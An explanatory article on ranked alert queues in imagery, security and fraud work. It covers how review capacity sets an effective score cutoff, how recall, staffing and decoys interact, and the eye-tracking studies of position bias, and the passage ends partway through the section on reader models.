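# Ranked alert queues: which machine detections analysts reach when review time runs out

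## What a ranked alert queue is

A ranked alert queue is a list of machine detections that software sorts by score, highest first, and that people review from the top. The software usually finds more detections than people have time to open, so everything below the point where they stop goes unread. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold below which the software discards detections, except that nobody chose the new threshold.

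Such queues are used in several kinds of work. Imagery cells are teams that examine satellite and drone pictures. Bredenkamp (2026), director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Congress that the agency's analysts use automatic object detection to triage what comes in. Counter-terrorism offices sort leads, and the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes the FBI's director as writing that every tip from the public gets a "lead value", meant to bring the gravest threats to the front. Security operations centres watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes their staff's job as filtering a stream of software warnings, then prioritising what is left.

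### From sensor to analyst

Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of coast in one pass. Software cuts the picture into small overlapping squares, called chips, and a neural network gives each chip a confidence score between 0 and 1. A chip that scores 0.9 is more likely to show the object the team is looking for than a chip that scores 0.6.

Next the software drops detections that score below the stated threshold, a cutoff someone has chosen deliberately, such as 0.5. Because the chips overlap, one object can produce several detections, so the software may also merge neighbouring detections. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, ran about 19.7 million chips from south-east China through a detector. Of these, 2,079 passed a threshold of 0.9, and merging reduced these to 354 candidate places, which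 the software ranked by their summed scores.

A detection that gets this far and is shown to a person is an alert. The analyst opens the top alert and confirms it, dismisses it or escalates it to someone with more time or authority. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a possible target appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

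In practice, analysts don't always close or escalate the alerts they open. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, one analyst each week was assigned to triage cyber security alerts. Bierma, Doak and Hudson report in *Learning to Rank for Alert Triage* that this analyst closed some alerts as false positives, promoted some to "events", and only viewed the vast majority. A record that someone opened an alert may therefore be very little evidence of what they thought of it.

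Suppose the software makes 1,000 detections overnight and the stated threshold of 0.5 removes 600, leaving a queue of 400 alerts. Two analysts can each review 50 alerts in a shift, so the team's review capacity is 100 alerts per shift. If 40 of the 400 alerts are real, the queue's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is 10%. Suppose also that there were 50 real objects along the coast that night, and the software missed ten of them or scored them under 0.5. Its recall, the share of real objects that it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall but reduce precision. A threshold of 0.3, for example, might bring in five of the missing ten objects, along with a few hundred more false alarms.

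Confidence also differs from importance. A fishing boat detected with 0.99 confidence may matter far less than a missile launcher detected with 0.6. The military metadata standard for targets in video has separate fields for target priority and target confidence, according to *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, documentation from the vendor ImpleoTV.

### Why 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

Scores between 0 and 1 look like probabilities, and organisations sometimes describe them that way. In its 2023 inventory of AI uses, the US Department of Justice states that the FBI's tip score "predicts the probability that a tip has lead value". The only way to test such a description is to count how many alerts at a given score turned out to be real. For alerts that scored about 0.9, it should be about nine in ten. Engineers call a detector calibrated if it passes this test at every score level.

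Neural network scores are often poor estimates of the probability that a detection is correct. Training can keep pushing scores towards 0 and 1 long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, because more extreme scores still improve the training objective. This can make the scores more confident than the evidence justifies.

The rarity of real sites makes scores even more misleading. Cannaday and colleagues trained their detector on 101 missile sites and 404 places without one, so one training example in five was a real site. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance in that mix, which is a generous assumption, it raised the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. In open country where one chip in 10,000 shows a site, the odds start at 1:9,999, and multiplying them by 36 gives a chance of only about 0.4% that the chip shows a site. In the actual search, each of the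 354 candidates rested on at least one chip scoring above 0.9, and 16 were real sites.

The order can still be correct despite all this. If rarity lowers the odds of every alert by the same factor, an alert scored 0.9 still belongs above one scored 0.8. Problems arise when people treat the score as a probability, for instance by planning a shift on the assumption that nine in ten of the top alerts will need follow-up. They may have little guidance against doing so. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that US intelligence and defence organisations have only limited doctrine for handling confidence scores.

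### Why queues outgrow teams

Rarity also explains why the queue is so long. Cannaday and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. Their calculation used half-metre imagery cut into chips 128 pixels (64 metres) wide, with half of each chip overlapping the next, so a new chip starts every 32 metres in both directions. The error figure implies about 8.8 million chips, but a grid covering a full square 100 kilometres on a side would have nearer 9.8 million, so the estimate is slightly low if anything.

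Nearly all of those errors would be false alarms, since nearly all of the chips are empty. Some would come from the same place, because the chips overlap so much that any point on the ground falls inside about four of them. One odd-looking farm building could account for four errors. But even 22,000 places, at ten seconds each, would take about 60 hours to check. Cannaday and colleagues worried that analysts who saw so many errors would tire of them and lose faith in machine assistance altogether.

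Detectors have improved since 2020, but their false alarms would still far outnumber real missile sites. The study area had 16 sites in about 90,000 square kilometres. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would make 8,800 errors there, and one with 99.99% accuracy would make 880. Even the more accurate detector would raise more than 50 false alarms for each real site.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event it detects is. Ndichu and colleagues call this a main cause of fatigue among security analysts. They cite measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack.

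The volume of raw material is also growing. According to CSIS, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Keeping up by eye alone would have taken about 31,000 analysts. Detection software does most of that work, but a lot remains. MeriTalk (2025), a government technology news site, reported that in May 2025 the then director of NGA spoke of sifting through "millions of detectors" (presumably "detections") a day. Bredenkamp expects NGA's intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If alerts grew at the same rate while staffing and detectors stayed as they are, the share that analysts could open would fall to less than a third of what it is now.

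### What sorting gains

In the earlier example, 40 of the 400 alerts are real and the team can open 100. What the team finds depends on the order in which the alerts appear.

| Order of the list | Real alerts among the 100 opened | What stays unread |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | About 10 | A random three-quarters of the queue |
| By time of arrival, oldest first | About 10, if real alerts come evenly through the night | Everything after a certain hour |
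| By score, highest first | 28, for a fairly good detector | Everything under a certain score |

In an unsorted list, each alert has the same one-in-four chance of being reviewed. Sorting by arrival time finds no more on average, but the team knows exactly which alerts it has not seen. If the analysts stopped at the alerts from three in the morning, they can tell the next shift. However, they will not have seen a launcher that appeared at four, even if the software scored it highly.

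In this example, the team finds nearly three times as many true alerts when it sorts by score, but that result depends on the assumed figure of 28. With a score unrelated to whether an alert is true, the team would find ten, as it does with the other two orders. With a perfect score, it would find all 40. Sorting changes only which alerts the team reads. The team leaves 300 of the 400 unopened in every order, so the uninvestigated rate, Ndichu and colleagues' term for the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, is always 75%.

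Ranking helps even when the team reviews the whole list, because analysts see urgent items sooner. The FBI's tip line received between four and five thousand calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Keys on AI Enhanced Capabilities for Law Enforcement*, in which a senior FBI official also said that a human assesses every tip. If that holds, a tip's score affects only how long it waits, but that wait may be critical when the tip concerns a threat to someone's life.

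Bierma and colleagues also argue that a long run of false positives can numb competent analysts until they fail to recognise a true one, so a list that starts with the important alerts should save their attention as well as their time. This is plausible, but the experiments measured how well a model could tell promoted alerts from closed ones. They did not give analysts the same alerts in different orders and count what each group found, so there is no estimate of how much sorting helps.

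### An unfinished list as a threshold

Suppose the hundredth alert, where the analysts in the example stop, scored 0.83. The team would have opened the same 100 alerts if someone had set the stated threshold to 0.83 that morning. The effective cutoff is the score of the last alert reviewed before time ran out, and here it is well above the 0.5 on the settings page.

Twelve real alerts are among the 300 that nobody opened, which lowers recall. The software detected 40 of the 50 objects on the coast, but the software and the team together found only 28, so recall for the whole operation fell from 80% to 56% even though no setting changed. The cutoff also varies from night to night. If Tuesday brings 800 alerts, the hundredth might score 0.91, and the team would not reach an object at 0.87 that it would have opened on Monday. The number of alerts, the spread of their scores and the team's review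 capacity are enough to calculate the cutoff.

The FBI has used one scoring system both to filter and to rank. According to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory, only social media posts that score above a set threshold go forward for review, while an undated version from the Department describes the highest-priority tips as first in the queue for human review. Staff could at least argue about the threshold. FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips* draws on internal documents from 2019, including an email in which an FBI technology specialist discussed a very small sample and pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow". The specialist warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. Nobody has occasion to write such an email about the effective cutoff in a ranked queue, because that cutoff depends on staffing, volume and when the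 shift ends.

How much this matters depends on how else analysts can find objects. Pierson reports that US imagery analysts still scan and identify a great deal by hand, so they can come across an object ranked 250th in the queue. Pierson would like machine detection to come first by default, with manual scanning as an exception that needs justifying. The case for this is strong where there is far too much imagery for people to scan unaided, but the change would also remove much of the chance of finding objects below the cutoff.

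The two kinds of line differ in whether an analyst can still review what falls below them. A detection under the stated threshold never enters the queue. An unread alert is still there the next day, and an analyst can get to it if a quiet hour comes before too many higher-scoring alerts arrive.

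## Calculating the effective cutoff

Before a shift begins, a manager can estimate the number of alerts, the spread of their scores and the team's review capacity, then use simple arithmetic to predict where review will stop.

### From minutes to a score

The formula for review capacity, written k, is:

k = analysts × usable minutes per analyst ÷ minutes per alert

Usable minutes are those left after breaks, handovers and meetings. Suppose three analysts each work a 12-hour shift, spend 80% of it on review and take four minutes per alert. Each analyst has 576 usable minutes, enough for 144 alerts, so k is 432.

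The queue for this shift holds N = 1,200 alerts, 60 of them real, and the stated threshold is 0.30. Most of the real alerts rank near the top, but some have low scores.

| Score | Alerts | Real alerts | Alerts so far | Real alerts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 80 | 24 | 80 | 24 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 120 | 14 | 200 | 38 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 160 | 9 | 360 | 47 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 6 | 560 | 53 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 280 | 4 | 840 | 57 |
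| 0.3–0.5 | 360 | 3 | 1,200 | 60 |

The analysts have time to review all 360 alerts in the top three bands and 72 of the 200 in the next. If scores are spread evenly within that band, the 72nd alert lies 36% of the way down from 0.7 to 0.6. The effective cutoff is therefore about 0.66, more than twice the stated threshold.

The effective cutoff is the score at rank k, which statisticians call the (1 − k/N) quantile. Here the team reads 36% of the queue, so the cutoff is the score in row 432 of the sorted list, and the remaining 64% of alerts fall below it. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a study of money-laundering detection, uses this definition for some of its models, setting the operating point at the k-th highest score, with k equal to 200 alerts a day.

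The stated threshold doesn't affect which alerts the team reads as long as it stays below 0.66. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.50 removes 360 alerts that nobody would have opened, and lowering it to 0.10 adds alerts to the bottom of the queue. Above 0.66, some of the analysts' review time goes unused. With a threshold of 0.9, the queue would hold 80 alerts and the team would finish in under two hours.

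Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, worked out how to catch as many rare cases as possible when a system may flag only a fixed share of cases. The best rule is to flag the most likely cases until the allowance runs out, which sets the threshold at the matching quantile of the scores. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, derived the same rule for public agencies that can screen only some of the people who may need help. A team that works down a ranked list until its time runs out therefore stops at the best threshold for its capacity, but only if the scores rank alerts by their true chance of being real, all real alerts matter equally, and all alerts take equally long to check. Even then, a manager needs to know the cutoff to judge whether the team has enough analysts.

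### Recall at depth k

Recall at depth k is the share of all real alerts that lie in the first k places of the list. In the example, the top three bands contain 47 real alerts, and the 72 alerts from the next band should contain about two more. The team reaches about 49 of the 60 real alerts, so recall at depth 432 is 82%. Real objects that never became alerts don't count in this figure, so recall for the whole operation is lower.

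About 11 real alerts remain among the 768 that nobody opens. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, who studied which answers from a language model a person should check, give a formula for the share of real cases among the unreviewed:

share real among unread = share real in the whole queue × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − k/N)

Here, about 1.4% of the unread alerts are real (5% × 0.18 ÷ 0.64). Those alerts are nearly a fifth of all real alerts in the queue, so reporting only that 98.6% of the unread alerts were false could make the loss seem trivial.

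Finding those 11 would take a lot of work. In the top band, analysts find a real alert about every 13 minutes of review. Finding one takes just over two hours around the cutoff and eight hours in the lowest band. Whether to review further down the queue depends on how much harm a missed alert could do.

Analysts may also want to stop long before their time runs out. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical care doctors in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of a warning system's alarms should be true. Analysts with the same standard would stop after about 87 alerts, having found 25 of the 60 real ones.

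Low recall can be a good result when there are more real alerts than a team has time to review. If a queue holds 336 real alerts and the team can open 100, even a perfect ranking reaches about 30% of them. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), on software that picks accounting entries for auditors, calls this limit the budget ceiling. In *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank clients, the top 1% of the ranking captured 18.3% of the positive cases, close to the ceiling of about 19%, and 95.3% of the clients in that top 1% were positive cases.

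Developers often describe a detector with one figure for the whole ranking, such as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In the example, AUROC is about 0.82. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of real cases, AUROC depends only on recall averaged over every possible review depth, so performance at a depth of 80% counts as much as performance at 5%, even if the team never gets past 5%. In one of their tests, two scores showed no clear difference in AUROC, but when people could review 5% of answers, ranking by one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than ranking by the other.

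Similarly, the most complex model in *KONTOGRAPH* scored 0.17 on another whole-ranking measure, while a much simpler one scored 0.005, yet both caught 91% of the confirmed cases at 200 alerts a day. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing rankings with k, the number of top-ranked alerts counted, set to match analysts' daily caseload.

Such a test can also show that a ranking is worse than random order. *CT0* (2026) describes a language model for cyber security and tests it on 1.59 million alerts, sorted into 47,064 groups. A team that used the model's ranking and had time to review a quarter of the queue would have reached 6% of the groups linked to labelled events. A random quarter would contain about 25% of them, and ranking groups by alert count would have reached 42%.

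### Changing one input at a time

The table below repeats the calculation with one change in each row.

| Change | Alerts in queue | Alerts opened | Effective cutoff | Real alerts reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 432 | 0.66 | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Volume doubles, same mix | 2,400 | 432 | 0.79 | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| 300 top-scoring decoys | 1,500 | 432 | 0.86 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| One analyst absent | 1,200 | 288 | 0.75 | 43 of 60 (72%) |

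When volume doubles, the team confirms 78 real alerts instead of 49, which would look like an improvement to a manager who counts only confirmed alerts. But the team also misses about 42 real alerts instead of 11, even though the detector is no worse and its AUROC is still 0.82.

Recall falls because capacity is a fixed number of alerts. Ratigan and colleagues define capacity as a cap on true and false alarms together, because hospital staff can attend to only so many patients. Many other studies report recall when people review some percentage of cases, which assumes that the team grows with the volume. Recall can vary a great deal with that percentage. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests protection for AI agents that spend money, one fraud detector had a recall of 26% when 1% of cases were reviewed, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%.

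Decoys, such as dummy launchers in a field or scripted traffic on a network, lower recall more than the same number of extra ordinary alerts. If 300 decoys outscore everything else, only 132 places remain for the original alerts, and the team reaches about 30 of the 60 real ones, a recall of about 50%. The same 25% increase in ordinary alerts would have left recall at 77%. Decoys would do less harm if analysts could dismiss them in less than four minutes.

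The number of decoys needed to hide an alert depends on its rank. In the original queue, an alert scoring 0.87 ranks about 116th, so analysts would still reach it unless more than 316 new alerts outranked it. An adversary can therefore keep analysts from seeing a real object by adding enough higher-scoring decoys, without making the object any harder to detect.

Losing one analyst cuts the team's capacity by a third but the number of real alerts it finds by only about an eighth, because the alerts it no longer reads are the least promising of those it would have read. A fourth analyst would find only about four more real alerts, because the next alerts in the queue are less promising still. Reading the whole queue would take nine analysts.

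### Why the cutoff moves between shifts

Staffing is often uncertain when the software ranks the alerts. *A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) treats capacity as a random number. The chance that anyone reaches rank i is then the chance that capacity is at least i. If three analysts turn up on four shifts in five and only two on the fifth, the team always reaches the first 288 alerts, reaches ranks 289 to 432 on 80% of shifts, and never gets any further. Vanderschueren and colleagues also prove that sorting by expected payoff, highest first, is best whatever the probabilities of different capacities. The team can therefore sort its list well without predicting absences, but it needs those predictions to know which alerts it will miss.

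A team misses more real alerts when volume is uneven, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 600 alerts arrive on Monday and 1,800 on Tuesday, with the usual mix. The cutoff is about 0.49 on Monday and 0.75 on Tuesday, and the team misses about 27 real alerts over the two shifts. With 1,200 alerts each day, it would miss about 22. On Monday, the team uses its spare time to review alerts that are very unlikely to be real, unless it has older alerts to go back to.

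The spread of scores can also shift when the weather, the season or the area under watch changes. A threshold that would have produced 432 alerts a day last month may produce 300 or 600 this month. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) attributes a mismatch in its early-warning system for financial securities to such a shift in scores. The system's threshold was set on earlier data to meet a target number of false alerts, but the number in later data may differ.

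Upgrading the detector can change the cutoff without changing which alerts analysts read. Suppose a new version raises every score but keeps the alerts in the same order, and the cutoff rises from 0.66 to 0.83. The team still opens the same 432 alerts. As Gulati and Wunder note, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the selection unchanged. More detections may now clear the stated threshold of 0.30, but they all enter the queue below the existing alerts.

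An upgrade that improves the ranking could instead lower the cutoff. If a new version halved the false alarms in every band and left the real alerts unchanged, the queue would shrink to 630 alerts. The cutoff would fall to about 0.51, and the team would reach about 57 of the 60 real alerts. Teams can therefore compare two versions of a detector by recall at depth 432, but not by the cutoff.

Tied scores make the cutoff less informative. If 600 alerts all score 0.99, the cutoff is 0.99, and some other rule, such as time of arrival, determines which 432 the team sees. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, so many legitimate sessions tied for the highest score that only a threshold above every score kept wrongful blocks strictly under 1%, and that threshold would have blocked nothing.

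### When there is no effective cutoff

If k is at least N, the team reads every alert and the stated threshold is the only cutoff. In the example, this requires at least nine analysts or a day with no more than 432 alerts.

There is also no single cutoff when analysts don't work in score order. They may open alerts as they arrive, pick a region they know or skip the kinds they find tedious. Some alerts scored 0.9 then stay unread while someone opens one scored 0.4. The lowest score among opened alerts is then very little help in describing what was reviewed during the shift, and it is more useful to record the share of alerts opened in each score band.

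If the queue's order is unrelated to the score, the team reaches the same share of real alerts as of all alerts. Fraiman and Fraiman build this into their capacity-adjusted detection rate, which is the share of real cases the system flags multiplied by the share of flags that people can process. In the example, the team can process 36% of the queue, which contains all 60 real alerts, so the team would find about 22 of them instead of 49.

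The stated threshold matters much more in an unranked queue. Raising it to 0.66 would leave only the 432 alerts that a team with a ranked queue would have read, so the order of review would no longer affect how many real alerts the team finds by the end of the shift.

Reviewing alerts in order of arrival can miss attacks even when the detector works well. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) replays attack data through an intrusion detector that passes on at most ten alerts in a rolling period. In one data set, four of the detector's five component models agreed on both labelled attack alerts, but the replay dropped both because earlier alerts had filled the ten places. Raising the cap recovered them. In a second data set, the replay kept both attack campaigns with a cap of ten but lost both with a cap of five.

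*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar queue for Brazil's instant payment system. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through even if no one has reviewed it. In the simulation, analysts reviewed held payments in order of arrival. Under a rule with fixed thresholds that also automatically blocked the highest-scoring payments, 2% of alerts expired with six analysts, 19% with five, 59% with four and 77% with three.

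Zeimarani and colleagues also tried a rule that raised the alert threshold as the queue grew. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired. But the rule stopped working when the scores became noisy, because the threshold could not rise above 0.999 and too many payments scored above that. In one such test, 99% of alerts expired. The review times in the simulation are assumptions, so the exact percentages would differ in a real bank.

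### Scheduling people for the busy hours

The formula for k treats the shift as one block of time, but alerts that need a quick response may come in bursts. In 2022, Chen, Duncklee and colleagues published a method in *PCAM* for scheduling security analysts around those bursts. They used records from Dartmouth College, where two commercial products had raised 8.1 million alerts in 44 days. The college's analysts judged 21,916 of them, or 0.27%, to be true.

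The method divides a 12-hour shift into 72 ten-minute slices and uses past data to estimate how many true alerts will arrive in each. An optimiser then schedules each analyst's work, rest and meals to minimise "uncovered" true alerts, those that no analyst examines. In each slice, that number is the expected true alerts minus the number the analysts on duty can process, or zero if they can process them all. Junior analysts process 5 alerts an hour, senior ones 7.5 and principal ones 10.

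For the day shift, the cheapest team expected to leave no alerts uncovered had 6 junior, 8 senior and 8 principal analysts and cost $98,000 a fortnight. At the same budget, a simpler schedule that maximised everyone's working time left about 45 true alerts uncovered. Reducing that number to zero under the simpler schedule required $147,000. The night shift needed 13 analysts and $55,000, compared with $83,000 under the simpler schedule.

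The day team could process about 2,000 alerts in a shift, before breaks, and only about 280 true ones arrived on average. That comparison overstates the team's spare capacity, because weekday true alerts were concentrated between noon and 3 p.m. and the calculation doesn't let analysts use a quiet slice to catch up on a busy one. Timing also mattered in *PixSim*, where matching staff to the daily pattern of arrivals under the rule with fixed thresholds cut expired alerts from 52% to 2% with no extra staff hours.

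PCAM's calculation also assumes that false alarms take up none of the analysts' time. A separate classifier has to discard them first, because the day and night teams together could open less than 2% of all the alerts. Chen and colleagues replayed six further days of data and reported that the schedule left no true alert uncovered. But on those days the classifier recognised only 90% to 97% of the true alerts, and PCAM discards whatever the classifier labels false. The reported full coverage presumably means that the schedule had enough capacity, not that analysts would have seen every true alert.

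The schedules also performed worse when staffing or the number of true alerts differed from the plan. With a fifth of the analysts' capacity absent, the team covered only about three-quarters of true alerts. When Chen and colleagues randomly varied the number of true alerts in each slice, the basic schedule left 72% uncovered by day and 77% by night. A version that planned for such variation left 34% and 42% uncovered. This was a severe test, since the altered day shifts averaged 502 true alerts instead of about 280.

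### More analysts or a better detector

A manager who wants to miss fewer real alerts can add analysts or improve the ranking. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared these options in a mathematical model and in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where the aim was to identify those at risk of long-term unemployment. Slightly increasing the share of people screened usually helped more than an equal increase in the share of variation that the predictions explained. Improving the predictions helped more only when they already explained almost none or almost all of the variation.

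That result may not carry over to alert queues. The proofs cover cases where the group to find is fairly large, or at least as large as the number of people the agency can screen. But in the example, 5% of the alerts are real and the team can open 36%. With a fourth analyst, the team would find about four more real alerts, while halving the false alarms would let it find about seven more. Matching that by hiring would take between two and three extra analysts.

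A team can also train its detector with its review capacity in mind. Vanderschueren and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives as much weight to cases nobody will reach as to those near the top. They trained models to rank the top of the list correctly, weighting each position by the chance that someone would reach it. Across a variety of data sets, these models had higher expected profit and precision than ordinary classifiers.

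Fraiman and Fraiman report a much larger gain on credit card records from Taiwan, but most of it would not help a team that already has a ranked list. In their illustration, a bank has 10,000 clients, of whom 200 will default, and can review 600. A standard classifier with its default threshold finds fewer than one future defaulter, because it hardly ever predicts a default. Setting the threshold to fit the bank's capacity raises the number to about 60. Analysts who work down a ranked list until their time runs out already get this benefit. A better order could still help them, and in most of Fraiman and Fraiman's tests, a model trained with the capacity limit in mind found more defaulters than one that only had its threshold adjusted.

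## How list position changes what people examine and believe

The calculations so far assume that analysts open every alert down to the effective cutoff and judge each one with equal care. But analysts may skip some alerts, and they may believe an alert more readily because it is near the top. Both are forms of position bias, any effect that an item's place in a list has on how people treat it, regardless of its content.

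A team can therefore lose real alerts because analysts never look at them, or because analysts look but don't judge them fairly. Researchers have studied both problems in web search, where they can show people the same results in different orders and record what each person looks at and chooses.

### Where searchers look

An eye tracker uses a camera and reflections from the eye to work out where someone is looking. Researchers mostly count fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot, because people take in most information during them. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues recruited 34 Cornell undergraduates and got usable eye data from 29. Each student used Google to answer the same ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page and five for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. A results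 page usually listed ten links, each with a title, an address and a short extract.

The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but their first click was far more often on the first result. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski write in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* that Granka, Joachims and Gay had reported the same pattern in 2004.

Students' attention fell faster after the second result and changed again around the sixth or seventh, where the screen ended. Those who scrolled further gave the remaining results fairly equal attention, so some of the apparent effect of rank comes from screen size. In a queue that shows 20 alerts at a time, attention may well drop in a similar way after the twentieth, even if the twenty-first has almost the same score.

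The students read mostly from top to bottom but skipped some results. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. The true shares are probably a little higher, because the tracker missed some looks. Even so, a click on the third result did not prove that the student had considered the two above it. Similarly, analysts who pick alerts from a list may have read less of it than the lowest rank they opened suggests.

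### What happens when the order changes

The first result on a normal page is usually the best, so students who clicked on it may have judged well. To separate the effect of rank from that of quality, Joachims and colleagues recruited 22 more students and altered the Google results pages they saw. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected the pages had been altered. Separate judges then ordered the results by how promising they looked.

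In 2007, Joachims, Granka and colleagues published a fuller account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, which gives the number of clicks on the top two results. The table combines the groups that saw the normal and swapped orders.

| Judges' view of the top two results | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
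| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

When the two results were equally good, students chose the first one five times as often as the second. They still favoured the first when the second was better, but by much less, so they were paying some attention to content. The numbers are small, and the clicks came from fewer than 22 students. Several clicks by one person are weaker evidence than the same number from different people.

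In 2005, Joachims and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's ability to rank. The 2007 article concludes only that position had a substantial influence, and offers trust as a conjecture. That caution seems right, because at least some of the clicks have a simpler explanation. In the first phase, students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand in only 57% of cases. In the other cases, they could not have preferred the first result to the second because they had not compared them. They may have found something good enough and stopped.

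Students who saw the reversed pages partly made up for the bad order by clicking less often and further down the page, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66. But the results they clicked were still worse, averaging 2.45 instead of 2.10 in the judges' ordering, where 1 is best. Joachims and colleagues call this a quality-of-context bias, meaning that people judge an item partly by the quality of the items around it. If analysts do the same, a mediocre alert would have a better chance of escalation when the rest of the queue is poor.

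*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007), the best-known paper from this group, reports that students examined degraded lists more closely but were still less successful. It is probably not independent evidence, because it has the same three conditions as the earlier work and several of the same authors. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) also gives the sample as 22 Cornell undergraduates with ten questions each, which matches the second phase of the earlier work. The three papers seem to rest on one small experiment with altered rankings.

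*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) reports a separate test in Dublin, in which 30 science undergraduates used an imitation of Google to answer 16 questions about computing. Each student saw some lists of results in the normal order and some reversed. With the normal order, 70% of first clicks went to the result that Google ranked best. With the order reversed, that result's share fell to 10%, while 41% went to the worst result, now at the top. The good results were easy enough to recognise that when another 14 students ranked a sample of results shown in random order, their average rankings agreed closely with Google's.

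Keane and colleagues doubted that trust in Google was the main cause, because two of them, O'Brien and Keane, had earlier found the bias even with plain text lists. They favoured satisficing as the explanation, which means people take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. This would also explain why some students searched to the bottom of a reversed page, since they found nothing good enough near the top.

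Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the Cornell experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Reversing the list again made people work harder, and they spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 16.5 on a normal one. But the best result kept much more of its appeal when it moved down the page than it had in Dublin. It received up to 80% of first clicks at the top, about 55% in second place and about 50% at the bottom.

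In the statistical analysis by Schultheiß and colleagues, position affected what the students looked at more than relevance did. Relevance had by far the stronger influence on clicks, though position still had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that courses on web searching may have helped the students, most of whom were taking subjects related to library and information studies, and that searchers in general may have become more capable over ten years.

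The way Schultheiß and colleagues measured relevance may also have contributed. Each student rated the results right after using them to solve the task, and someone who had just found the answer through a link would naturally rate that link as relevant. This would strengthen the connection between relevance and clicks. The researchers consider it an advantage that the same people searched and rated. Their method captures what each person thought, but the Cornell group's outside judges are better suited to showing whether a searcher chose badly.

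### Looked at but not chosen

These experiments show that a good result gets fewer clicks when it moves down the list, but not how many people missed it and how many saw it but didn't click. Guan and Cutrell (2007) measured both in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*. They gave each of 18 people, aged 18 to 50, six searches for a particular site and six for a piece of information. They placed the best result at position 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8 on the page.

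The table converts their percentages for the information tasks back into numbers of people.

| Position of the best result | Never looked at it | Looked but did not click | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 0 |

When the best result was at position 4, nearly everyone looked at it, but only three people chose it. Most people never saw it when it was at position 8. Clicks alone would show a steady decline down the page, but the main reason for the decline changes around the fifth result, from people not choosing results they have seen to people not seeing them.

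The decline was gentler in the site-finding tasks. At position 8, ten of the 18 people looked at the right site and four clicked on it. An official homepage is easy to recognise from its title and address, but a short extract often leaves doubt about whether a page contains the answer. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people who were unsure followed the search engine's order. When the best result was low on the page, people clicked on the first result 46% of the time, averaged over both kinds of task.

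The middle column has two limitations. First, the counts cover only a person's first encounter with the page, so someone who tried the top result and later came back for the right one is not counted as a success. Second, Guan and Cutrell counted any pause of at least a tenth of a second as a look, which is hardly long enough to assess an extract. They also found that people spent less time on average looking at the best result as it moved down the page. Some of those who "looked but did not click" may therefore never have taken in the result.

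### Three models of a reader

Researchers have turned these observations into formulas that predict clicks from rank. The same formulas can describe an analyst who confirms alerts. The numbers in the examples here are invented.

**Examination.** In the simplest model, people click on an item if they look at it and judge it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at rank) × P(judged relevant)

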